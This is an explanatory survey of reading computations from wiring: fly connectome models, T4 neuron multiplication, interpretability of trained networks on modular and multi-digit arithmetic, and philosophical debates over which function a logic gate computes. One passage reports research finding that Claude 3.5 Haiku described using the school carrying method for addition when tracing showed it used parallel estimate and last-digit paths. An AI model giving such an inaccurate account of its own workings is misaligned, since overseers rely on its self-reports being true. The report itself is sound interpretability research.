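Even with the full connectome and training, the 50 models did not always make the same predictions. T4c cells respond to upward motion in real flies, but in the models some preferred upward motion, some downward, and some had no preference. The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, 5.297, but the downward group's error was less than half a percent higher, at 5.316. The two groups differed in whether two input cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, responded to bright or dim light. A single measurement of T4c in a real fly would rule out the wrong group and also show which kind of light Mi4 and Mi9 each respond to.

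The choice of task also relied on information from outside the connectome, because earlier experiments had shown that this circuit detects motion. Kording and colleagues object that the numbers might have to change for the model to perform another task. The model leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that alter the brain's state, and its best version wrongly predicted the response of Tm4, an important cell type.

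In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the connections between a fly's neurons that six cell types probably respond to the orientation of lines and edges, and so help the fly see shapes. He made this prediction without training a model on a task, and left it for later experiments to test.

### How many neurons to record

Since the connectome alone does not determine the activity, it would help to know how many recordings would fill the gap. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of simulated networks. The first network, the "teacher", played the part of a real brain. The second, the "student", had the same connections but didn't have the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. In a simple network of this kind, the activity r<sub>i</sub>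 of neuron i might tend towards

f(g<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>ij</sub> r<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>),

where f is a fixed function. The connectome gives the connection strengths W, but each neuron's sensitivity g and baseline b are unknown.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to match the activity of only some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the others much better than chance. Without the connectome, the student failed to predict the unrecorded neurons, even if it matched the recorded ones.

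The number of recordings needed depends not on the number of neurons but on the dimensionality of their activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it. A large network whose activity combines five patterns may therefore need no more recordings than a small one. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

Two of the teachers used real fly connectomes, from the larva's movement circuit and the circuit for the adult's sense of direction. But their activity was still simulated, so the student had exactly the right connections and the right general rule for a neuron. In a real worm or fly, as Randi and colleagues found, some signals don't travel along the connections.

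### Whole brains in 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and controls a simulated body that walks, feeds and grooms itself. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credits the result to the connections, the synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a simple standard rule for when a neuron fires. He reports a "behavior accuracy" of 91% for the model.

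Others were unconvinced. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* quotes a neuroscientist who asked for extraordinary evidence, "not just cool visuals". Two weeks later, Brunton, Abe and colleagues presented a network, based on a worm's connectome, that controlled a virtual fly with the help of deep learning. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes it as a worm's brain in a fly's body. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for six-legged walking. A simulated fly that walks convincingly is therefore weak evidence that its wiring explains how real flies walk. The predictions of Lappalainen and colleagues are better evidence because they concern individual neurons that others had already measured.

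Researchers can also draw different conclusions from the same kind of map. Studies that count steps find short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly brain, which might mean that signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* simulated how activity would flow along the connections and instead found small, largely independent groups of neurons, so stimulating one group had little effect on the rest. According to the study, only experiments on living brains can determine how far signals spread.

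*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) models the fly larva's brain. The overall size of the model's response depends mainly on how many connections the neurons have and how strong those connections are. The exact wiring affects where each input goes and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning.

Mouse models cover only parts of the brain, and the largest recent ones rely heavily on recordings of neural activity. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (*Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, 2026) modelled about 67,000 neurons of the mouse's primary visual cortex. They combined a connectome with measurements of individual cells and synapses, then trained the model on recorded responses to moving stripes. The trained model predicted responses to new contrasts and natural scenes. These predictions are a real test of the model,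 but because its training included neural activity, they don't show how much the wiring alone could predict.

### A neuron that multiplies

The fly's T4 cells are also one of the best-understood cases of multiplication in a brain. A light-sensitive cell in the eye registers changes at only one point, so its signal alone doesn't show which way something is moving. In the classic Hassenstein–Reichardt model, a motion detector takes signals from two neighbouring points, delays one of them and multiplies the two. An edge moving in the preferred direction reaches the delayed point first, so both signals arrive together and the product is large. If the edge moves the other way, the signals arrive at different times and the product stays small.

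Connectomes had already shown which cells form synapses with a T4 cell and where. Mi9 cells connect at one end of its branches, Mi1 and Tm3 cells in the middle, and Mi4 and C3 cells at the other end. This layout suits a motion detector, but it does not show how the cell could multiply its input signals.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, found how a T4 cell multiplies its inputs. In the dark, Mi9 cells release glutamate, which opens chloride channels in the T4 cell's membrane. Current then leaks out easily, so an excitatory signal has little effect on the cell's voltage. Light switches the Mi9 cells off, the channels close, and the T4 cell's electrical resistance rises. Since voltage equals current times resistance, an excitatory signal from Mi1 and Tm3 arriving then has a larger effect.

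Leaving out Mi4 and C3, their equation for the cell's voltage is

V = (E<sub>Mi9</sub> g<sub>Mi9</sub> + E<sub>exc</sub> g<sub>exc</sub> + E<sub>leak</sub> g<sub>leak</sub>) / (g<sub>Mi9</sub> + g<sub>exc</sub> + g<sub>leak</sub>).

Each g measures how easily current flows through one kind of channel, and each E is the voltage that channel pulls the cell towards. Groschner and colleagues give E as −71 mV for the Mi9 channels, −21 mV for the excitatory ones and −65 mV for the leak, with g<sub>leak</sub> = 0.5. For illustration, suppose that g<sub>Mi9</sub> is 1 in the dark and 0 in the light, and that an excitatory signal raises g<sub>exc</sub> from 0 to 0.5.

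| Mi9 | Excitatory signal | Voltage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | no | −69 mV | – |
| off | no | −65 mV | 4 mV |
| on | yes | −57 mV | 12 mV |
| off | yes | −43 mV | 26 mV |

The rise in the last row is 10 mV larger than the 16 mV sum of the two separate effects. This extra 10 mV appears only when both events coincide. Groschner and colleagues call the operation "multiplication-like" because an exact multiplier would give no rise for either event alone.

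The wiring alone could not have shown that glutamate inhibits T4 cells. Flies have several receptors for glutamate, including one that lets positive ions in, so a synapse that releases glutamate does not necessarily inhibit. Groschner and colleagues applied glutamate to T4 cells in living flies and measured a 25% fall in the cells' electrical resistance. The effect disappeared when they silenced the gene for a particular chloride channel.

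They also recorded the voltages of T4 cells and their five main types of input cell while edges moved across the fly's view. During these recordings, they passed small currents into the T4 cells to track their resistance. The resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value just before the voltage rose, but only when a bright edge moved in the preferred direction.

Silencing the channel gene made T4 cells less selective for direction. For edges moving 60° away from the preferred direction, normal cells responded at 73% of their maximum and altered cells at 90%. Flies with the gene silenced in their T4 and T5 cells turned too strongly in response to bright moving edges and could not keep a dark bar in front of them.

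Even with all these measurements, Groschner and colleagues fitted twelve parameters in the model of the T4 cell to the cell's recorded voltages. The model also leaves out about 15% of the cell's inputs.

Another insect neuron seems to multiply in a different way. Groschner and colleagues mention a cell in locusts that detects approaching objects. It adds the logarithms of two signals and converts the sum exponentially into a firing rate, as in

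xy = e<sup>ln x + ln y</sup>.

*Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* instead attributes this cell's response to the network of neurons that feed into it. A program can find a full adder in a netlist however its gates are arranged, because the function of each gate is known. To find a multiplier in a connectome, researchers would first have to measure what the individual cells do.

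## Reading arithmetic from trained neural networks

A trained network's file contains much of what a connectome lacks, including the exact strength and sign of every connection. Finding a short description of what the network computes is still much harder than for a chip, because training doesn't follow the conventions that chip analysts rely on.

A trained network has no library of standard parts, because each unit has its own weights, often hundreds, and no two units have to match. Training also need not produce modules. Even the hand-designed MD5 network was easier to read in this respect, since its layers followed a repeating pattern.

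Continuous values add to the difficulty because a network has no equivalent of a chip's noise margins. A small weight or activation may affect the output, and the reader has to measure whether it does. One unit may also take part in several unrelated computations.

Most of the networks below are transformers, the type behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, such as words or numbers, and gives each token a list of values called the residual stream. Attention layers copy information between tokens, in proportions they recalculate for each input. MLP layers then process each token's list with ordinary units, usually called neurons. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest score is the model's top answer.

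### What a single neuron does

A feature is something about the input that a network represents, such as a number being even. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs instead of representing a single feature. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

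The usual explanation was superposition. A network with more features than neurons can represent each feature as a direction in the space of activations, instead of giving it its own neuron. Spaces with many dimensions contain many directions that are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in 1,000 dimensions is typically about 0.03 in magnitude, so features along them barely interfere. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few features from a much longer list.

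In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation. The best-known example of superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, now points out that no later neuron reads the combination back out. After changes to Inception's architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

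Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These estimates depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one job with offshoots, but another reader might count several.

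A neuron can seem to represent unrelated concepts because researchers study what activates it rather than what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), research for Anthropic's Fellows program, gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the token "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

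Neurons also seem a practical place to start. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in one Qwen model's expert layers (groups of neurons that the model switches on for only some tokens), which raised its loss by just 2.9%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

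That leaves many neurons to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of these neurons had one clear job, a list of all 286,000 jobs would be a long description.

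In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that each side is right about a different part of the model. The residual stream needs more compression and probably uses something like superposition. The MLP neurons probably don't, because interference everywhere would create too much noise.

Almost all this evidence comes from running models on text and switching parts off, and researchers would not have found it from the weights alone. A plausible label is also weak evidence by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Arithmetic is a better test because researchers can write down an exact formula and compare it with the network.

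### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition has become the standard test case for reading trained networks. It adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clocks do this with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly learned to add the other pairs, an effect called grokking. Its internal mechanism had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, but this could not be seen from its answers alone because its accuracy on new pairs stayed low.

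The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is called the frequency. It stores the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Its attention and MLP layers then combine the two angles using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

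At each frequency, the score for a candidate answer c is 1 if c is the correct remainder and smaller otherwise. The network adds these scores over several frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

For example, when p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. For k = 1, the angles for 5 and 4 are about 257.1° and 205.7°. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum of these angles, which correspond to 102.9°, the angle for 2. The table gives the scores at all three distinct frequencies for p = 7.

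| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest can be tiny. With p = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Other frequencies help because they place those neighbours further from the correct answer on the circle.

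A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the network's weights to find the frequencies, then ran the network to check whether it used those frequencies.

| Test | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which frequencies appear in the input weights? | Weights | Six of 56, of which later layers use five |
| Do the output weights consist of waves at those five frequencies? | Weights | Yes, with an error below 0.55% |
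| Does each neuron follow a formula with one frequency? | Runs | For 433 of 512 neurons, it explains over 85% of the variance |
| Do the neurons together represent the cosine and sine of w(a + b)? | Runs | Yes, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained |
| Do the final scores match the formula? | Runs | It explains 95% of the variance |
| What if only the five frequencies remain in the scores? | Runs with changes | The loss falls by 70% |

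The formula is an approximation, unlike the description of a multiplier as ab. But the network did better when the parts of its scores that the formula left out were removed, so most of what those parts contained was probably not useful computation.

### A second algorithm for the same task

The trigonometric identities contain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). A ReLU doesn't multiply, but attention can multiply values from one token by proportions that depend on other tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks with p = 59, one with normal attention and one with constant attention proportions. They called the algorithm above the Clock and found that the network with constant attention used a different one, the Pizza.

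The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The point may be on either side of the centre, but an absolute value removes that difference, and two ReLUs can compute it, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for c becomes

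|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still score poorly. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

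The input weights usually form circles in both networks, so those weights alone don't distinguish the algorithms. Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart by running the networks. The Pizza treats its two inputs symmetrically, so a small change to either should affect the scores in the same way. The symmetry measure was 99% for the network with constant attention but 33% for the other. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, a researcher might have wrongly concluded from the 75% that the Clock formula partly explained the network.

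Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the same trained networks and disputed the distinction. They grouped the neurons by frequency and found that, in both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in the signals entering each group. The signals filled a disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza do, whereas the Clock's angle sums would lie only on its rim. They conclude that the Clock does not occur in practice. However, they measured the signals entering the neurons, while Zhong and colleagues mostly measured the final scores, which may still differ between the two networks.

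A more general description can cover both algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the networks with the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. If p = 91 and the answer leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency in a trained network similarly favours a group of candidates, but they only need to be close together on that frequency's circle rather than share an exact remainder. Only the correct answer is in every frequency's group.

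This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, a number m is enough to separate the correct answer from every rival by a fraction δ of the top score, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. For a p 100 times larger, it is 7.6, so eight are enough. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of p.

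### An algorithm read from the weights

In simpler networks, the weights reveal nearly all of the algorithm. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo p = 23. Each neuron's input weights form a cosine wave at a single frequency, cos(wj + φ) for the number j, and its output weights form another at the same frequency, cos(wj + ψ). The phases φ and ψ set where each wave starts, and ψ is always twice φ.

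The doubled phase makes the network add. For their theory, He and colleagues let neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. One neuron then contributes

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]<sup>2</sup> cos(wc + 2φ)

to the score for c. Multiplied out, this contains one term that doesn't depend on φ:

½ (1 + cos(w(a − b))) cos(w(a + b − c)).

The other terms contain 2φ or 4φ. Neurons with the same frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so these terms cancel when the network adds up the neurons' outputs. The group therefore produces a clean signal, even though each neuron alone adds unreliably.

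Summed over all frequencies, the signal has its highest peak at the correct answer, a + b, but it also has unwanted peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. A reader could predict this pattern without running the network, as long as the squared formula approximates its ReLUs well.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports circular layouts in many other networks that learn modular addition, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same waves in networks that process their inputs in sequence. Modular multiplication is harder to read. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the weights of networks that learn it lean towards either cosines or sines, rather than using just a few frequencies.

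A network could also multiply modulo p by adding exponents. For p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3 divided by 7. The remainders of 3<sup>5</sup> and 3<sup>4</sup> are 5 and 4, so 5 × 4 = 20 has the same remainder as 3<sup>9</sup>, which is 6. If a network placed these exponents on a circle, a reader who looked for waves in the numbers themselves would see many frequencies. Reading weights this way therefore requires a good guess about how the network arranges its numbers.

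### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition, among many other things, from their training text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

The models' activations for each number a are close to a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The a term gives a straight line and each cosine and sine pair gives a circle, and a line and a circle combine to make a helix. The numbers 7, 37 and 87 fall at the same point on the circle with T = 10, so this circle represents the last digit. The line and the circle with T = 100 represent roughly how large the number is.

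To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum, replaced the activations for the first number with the helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. Copying in the new number's complete activations raised the score by 8.34, and the helix alone raised it by 7.21, 86% as much. A general-purpose fit with the same number of components raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not have this effect.

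Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. A few attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, move the helices for a and b to the last token. Patching 17 of the 448 heads had 80% of the effect of patching them all. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn the two helices into the helix for a + b, and later layers convert this into output scores. The two researchers call this computation the Clock algorithm, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found no Clock in their small networks.

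All these tests required running the model. The patching tests used only sums that GPT-J answered correctly, so they don't explain why it gets almost one sum in five wrong. The helix also explains less outside addition. For multiplying a number by 1.5, it had 66% of the effect of the complete activations, less than the general-purpose fit had.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes addition differently, as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons recognise simple patterns, such as a result in a certain range or with a certain ending, and raise the scores of matching answers. One neuron in layer 30 most strongly favours "5", "005" and "05". A reader can find the favoured answers from the neuron's output weights, but has to run the model to see when the neuron is active. Together, these heuristics account for most of the model's accuracy on arithmetic.

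The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds whenever the result ends in 5 has an activation that repeats every ten numbers, so the circle with T = 10 can also describe it. It is harder to say whether the neurons as a group carry out one algorithm or only a collection of useful rules.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One path approximated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers traced these paths by running a substitute model built from learned features. They reported that this tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

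In these descriptions, the models add by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. This is enough for two-digit sums, because the estimate only has to be accurate to within about five. No part of the descriptions corresponds to a full adder, which a chip uses to compute each digit exactly and pass on the carry.

### Learning to multiply

Long multiplication has proved much harder to learn than addition. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. With ordinary training, even a 12-layer model got less than 1% of the answers right.

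The difficulty lies in how many digits each part of the answer depends on. If a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, then column k of the product has the running sum

s<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i+j=k</sub> a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> + ⌊s<sub>k−1</sub>/10⌋.

The last digit of the running sum for column k is digit k of the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For 47 × 86, the running sums are 42, 56 + 24 + 4 = 84, and 32 + 8 = 40, so the answer is 4042. As in a binary multiplier, the middle column has the most products, with four for four-digit numbers.

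Networks trained in the ordinary way learned the outer digits but failed to learn the middle ones, which are also the hard ones for decision diagrams. Apparently, no small step of gradient descent moves a network that computes only the outer digits towards one that combines the many products needed for the middle digits.

A network with just two layers and four attention heads per layer learned the task perfectly with a different training method. It first saw examples with all the intermediate steps written out. The researchers then removed those steps a few at a time, until the network had to produce the answer without them.

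The researchers ran the network and recorded its attention to see how it worked. At each position in the text, heads in the first layer attend to a pair of digits, one from each number, and store information about their product. When the network produces a digit of the answer, the second layer attends to the earlier positions that hold the products for that column. Simple linear formulas could also recover the running sums from this network's activations, but not from those of the network that had failed.

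The digits again have a wave-like arrangement. They lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one five-sided end and the odd digits on the other. A head that attends to two digits adds their positions, so different pairs tend to give different points.

A hardware multiplier has to form the same partial products, but it forms them differently.

| | Hardware multiplier | Trained transformer |
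|---|---|---|
| Partial product | An AND gate for each pair of bits | Information about two decimal digits, combined by a head |
| Storage | Wires, since all products exist at once | Earlier positions in the text |
| Routing to columns | Fixed wires in the netlist | Attention, calculated during each run |
| Addition | Separate adders | Spread over attention and MLP layers |
| Evidence of correctness | A proof for every input | Correct answers on test problems |

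The routing makes a transformer particularly hard to read from its weights. An analyst can follow the wire from each partial product to its adder in c6288, but the transformer uses the same heads for every column, and the analyst has to run the network to see what they connect.

Bai and colleagues used their explanation to fix ordinary training. They added a second goal, predicting the running sum in each column, and the same small network reached 99% accuracy without seeing the steps written out. This supports their diagnosis that ordinary training lacked a way to learn the intermediate sums, but it doesn't prove that they have described the whole computation.

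### Making networks easier to read

Researchers can also train networks to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The weights in the Breakout network that Astra wrote were also mostly zero.

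Researchers trained the models on Python code, then removed parts until only those needed for a simple task remained. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then copies that information to the end of the text. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models with a similar loss.

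A person can follow the connections of such a circuit in the weights. But to find it among the other weights, the researchers had to run the model on examples of the task. They also ran the model with parts switched off to confirm that the circuit was responsible for its performance on the task.

A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one with the same ability. Making the weights sparser also reduces what a model of a given size can do, and the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried to explain an existing ordinary model by linking a sparse one to it, but the results were preliminary.

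Parameter decomposition leaves the trained network unchanged and divides its weights into simpler pieces. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each table of weights W as a sum,

W ≈ u<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + u<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

In each piece, v picks out one pattern in the incoming values and u determines what to add to the outgoing ones. Any table can be written as such a sum in many ways. The method looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few pieces, and tests this by randomly weakening the others and checking that the output stays the same. Although the pieces consist entirely of weights, finding them requires many runs on example inputs.

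An earlier version needed so much computation, and was so sensitive to its settings, that it was impractical for all but very small networks. The stochastic version scaled better, although its first tests were on small models. Goodfire has since applied a successor called VPD to a language model. Linsefors notes that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons, and takes this as evidence against superposition there, since superposition would let a layer hold more features than neurons.

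## One structure, several readings

Two groups of researchers examined the same networks for modular addition and disagreed about which algorithm the networks use. Further measurements might settle that dispute. But someone who knew every physical fact about a system would still have to choose how to describe it, even if the system were a single logic gate.

### Swapping 0 and 1

In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe a gate whose voltages are either low (0.2 to 0.7 V) or high (1.0 to 1.5 V). Engineers usually let the high voltage stand for 1, but they could use the low voltage instead.

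| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The same gate is an AND gate if high voltage means 1 and an OR gate if low voltage means 1. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave a very similar example around 1950.

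The swap affects whole circuits too. In the eight-gate multiplier, every AND gate becomes an OR gate, and both XOR gates become XNOR gates, which give 1 if their inputs are equal. Swapping both bits of a 2-bit number x turns it into 3 − x, and swapping all the bits of a 4-bit number y turns it into 15 − y. A reader who takes low as 1 therefore finds that the circuit computes

15 − (3 − a)(3 − b) = 6 + 3a + 3b − ab.

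For example, inputs 1 and 2 give 13.

| Wires | Voltages | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>0</sub> | high, low | 10, or 2 | 01, or 1 |
| b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>0</sub> | low, high | 01, or 1 | 10, or 2 |
| outputs, largest first | low, low, high, low | 0010, or 2 | 1101, or 13 |

Both formulas hold for all sixteen input pairs and predict the same voltages. Most readers would prefer ab because it is shorter and people often build multipliers, but neither reason is a fact about the circuit.

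Some circuits compute the same function when the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. A NOT gate is still a NOT gate, and a full adder is still a full adder, because its rules for the sum (an odd number of ones) and the carry (a majority of ones) still hold. A half adder changes, because it behaves like a full adder whose third input is always 0. After the swap, that missing input counts as 1, so the circuit computes x + y + 1.

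Fresco and colleagues call the unchanged functions self-dual and note that any circuit built only from self-dual parts is also self-dual. A chain of full adders therefore adds in both readings, as long as its first carry is an input. Only one in 256 functions of four bits is self-dual, and only one in 65,536 functions of five bits. But engineers don't pick functions at random, and the self-dual functions include addition.

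### Signed and unsigned numbers

Even after deciding which voltage is 1, a reader must decide what number a row of bits represents. The bits 1011 mean 11 in the unsigned code but −5 in the signed one, where the top bit is worth −8 instead of 8. If a 4-bit adder adds 0010 to 1011, it outputs 1101, which is correct in both codes, since 11 + 2 = 13 in the unsigned code and −5 + 2 = −3 in the signed one.

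This works because the two meanings of a row of four bits are either equal or 16 apart, and an adder that drops its last carry ignores multiples of 16. One adder can therefore serve both codes, and no test of the adder alone can show which code its designer intended.

A multiplier that keeps the whole product, as the eight-gate circuit does, does distinguish the two codes. Multiplying 1011 by 0010 should give 00010110, or 22, in the unsigned code and 11110110, or −10, in the signed one. These products differ only in their first four bits.

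In a complete processor, the circuits that use the adder's output may also show which code applies. A circuit that tests which of two numbers is larger must rank 1011 above 0010 in one code and below it in the other. Examining more of the structure can therefore help a reader choose between the codes, much as the carries in c6288 help to identify the order of its input wires.

### Philosophers on the AND gate

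Fresco and colleagues conclude that there is often no fact about which function a physical system computes. They don't consider this a problem to solve, and suggest that brains might benefit from it by using one group of neurons for several tasks.

Other philosophers think that something outside a system's physical structure determines which function it computes. *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst 2016) describes two arguments for this view and rejects both. The first, from Mark Sprevak, concerns a gate like the one above. The voltages alone don't make it an AND gate or an OR gate, so Sprevak argues that we need to know what the voltages represent to identify the computation.

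The second argument, by Oron Shagrir, concerns a pair of gates that respond to three voltage ranges: low (below 2.5 V), middle (2.5 to 5 V) and high (above 5 V).

| The two inputs, in either order | Output of gate A | Output of gate B |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low |
| low, middle | middle | middle |
| middle, middle | middle | middle |
| low, high | middle | high |
| middle, high | middle | high |
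| high, high | high | middle |

If only high counts as 1, gate A is an AND gate and gate B is an XOR gate, so together they are a half adder. If middle and high both count as 1, both gates are OR gates, and the pair can't add. Shagrir concludes that we need to know what task the system performs. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir 2022) uses such cases to argue that the meaning of a system's states is part of what makes them computational.

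Dewhurst agrees that the voltages don't determine the logical function, but argues that they do determine the computation. The first gate has a mirror image, which outputs a high voltage if at least one input is high. Either gate could serve as an AND gate in some system, but if both were in the same system, their voltages would be enough to tell them apart. According to Dewhurst, the pattern of voltages is the computation, and calling it "AND" is a further interpretation.

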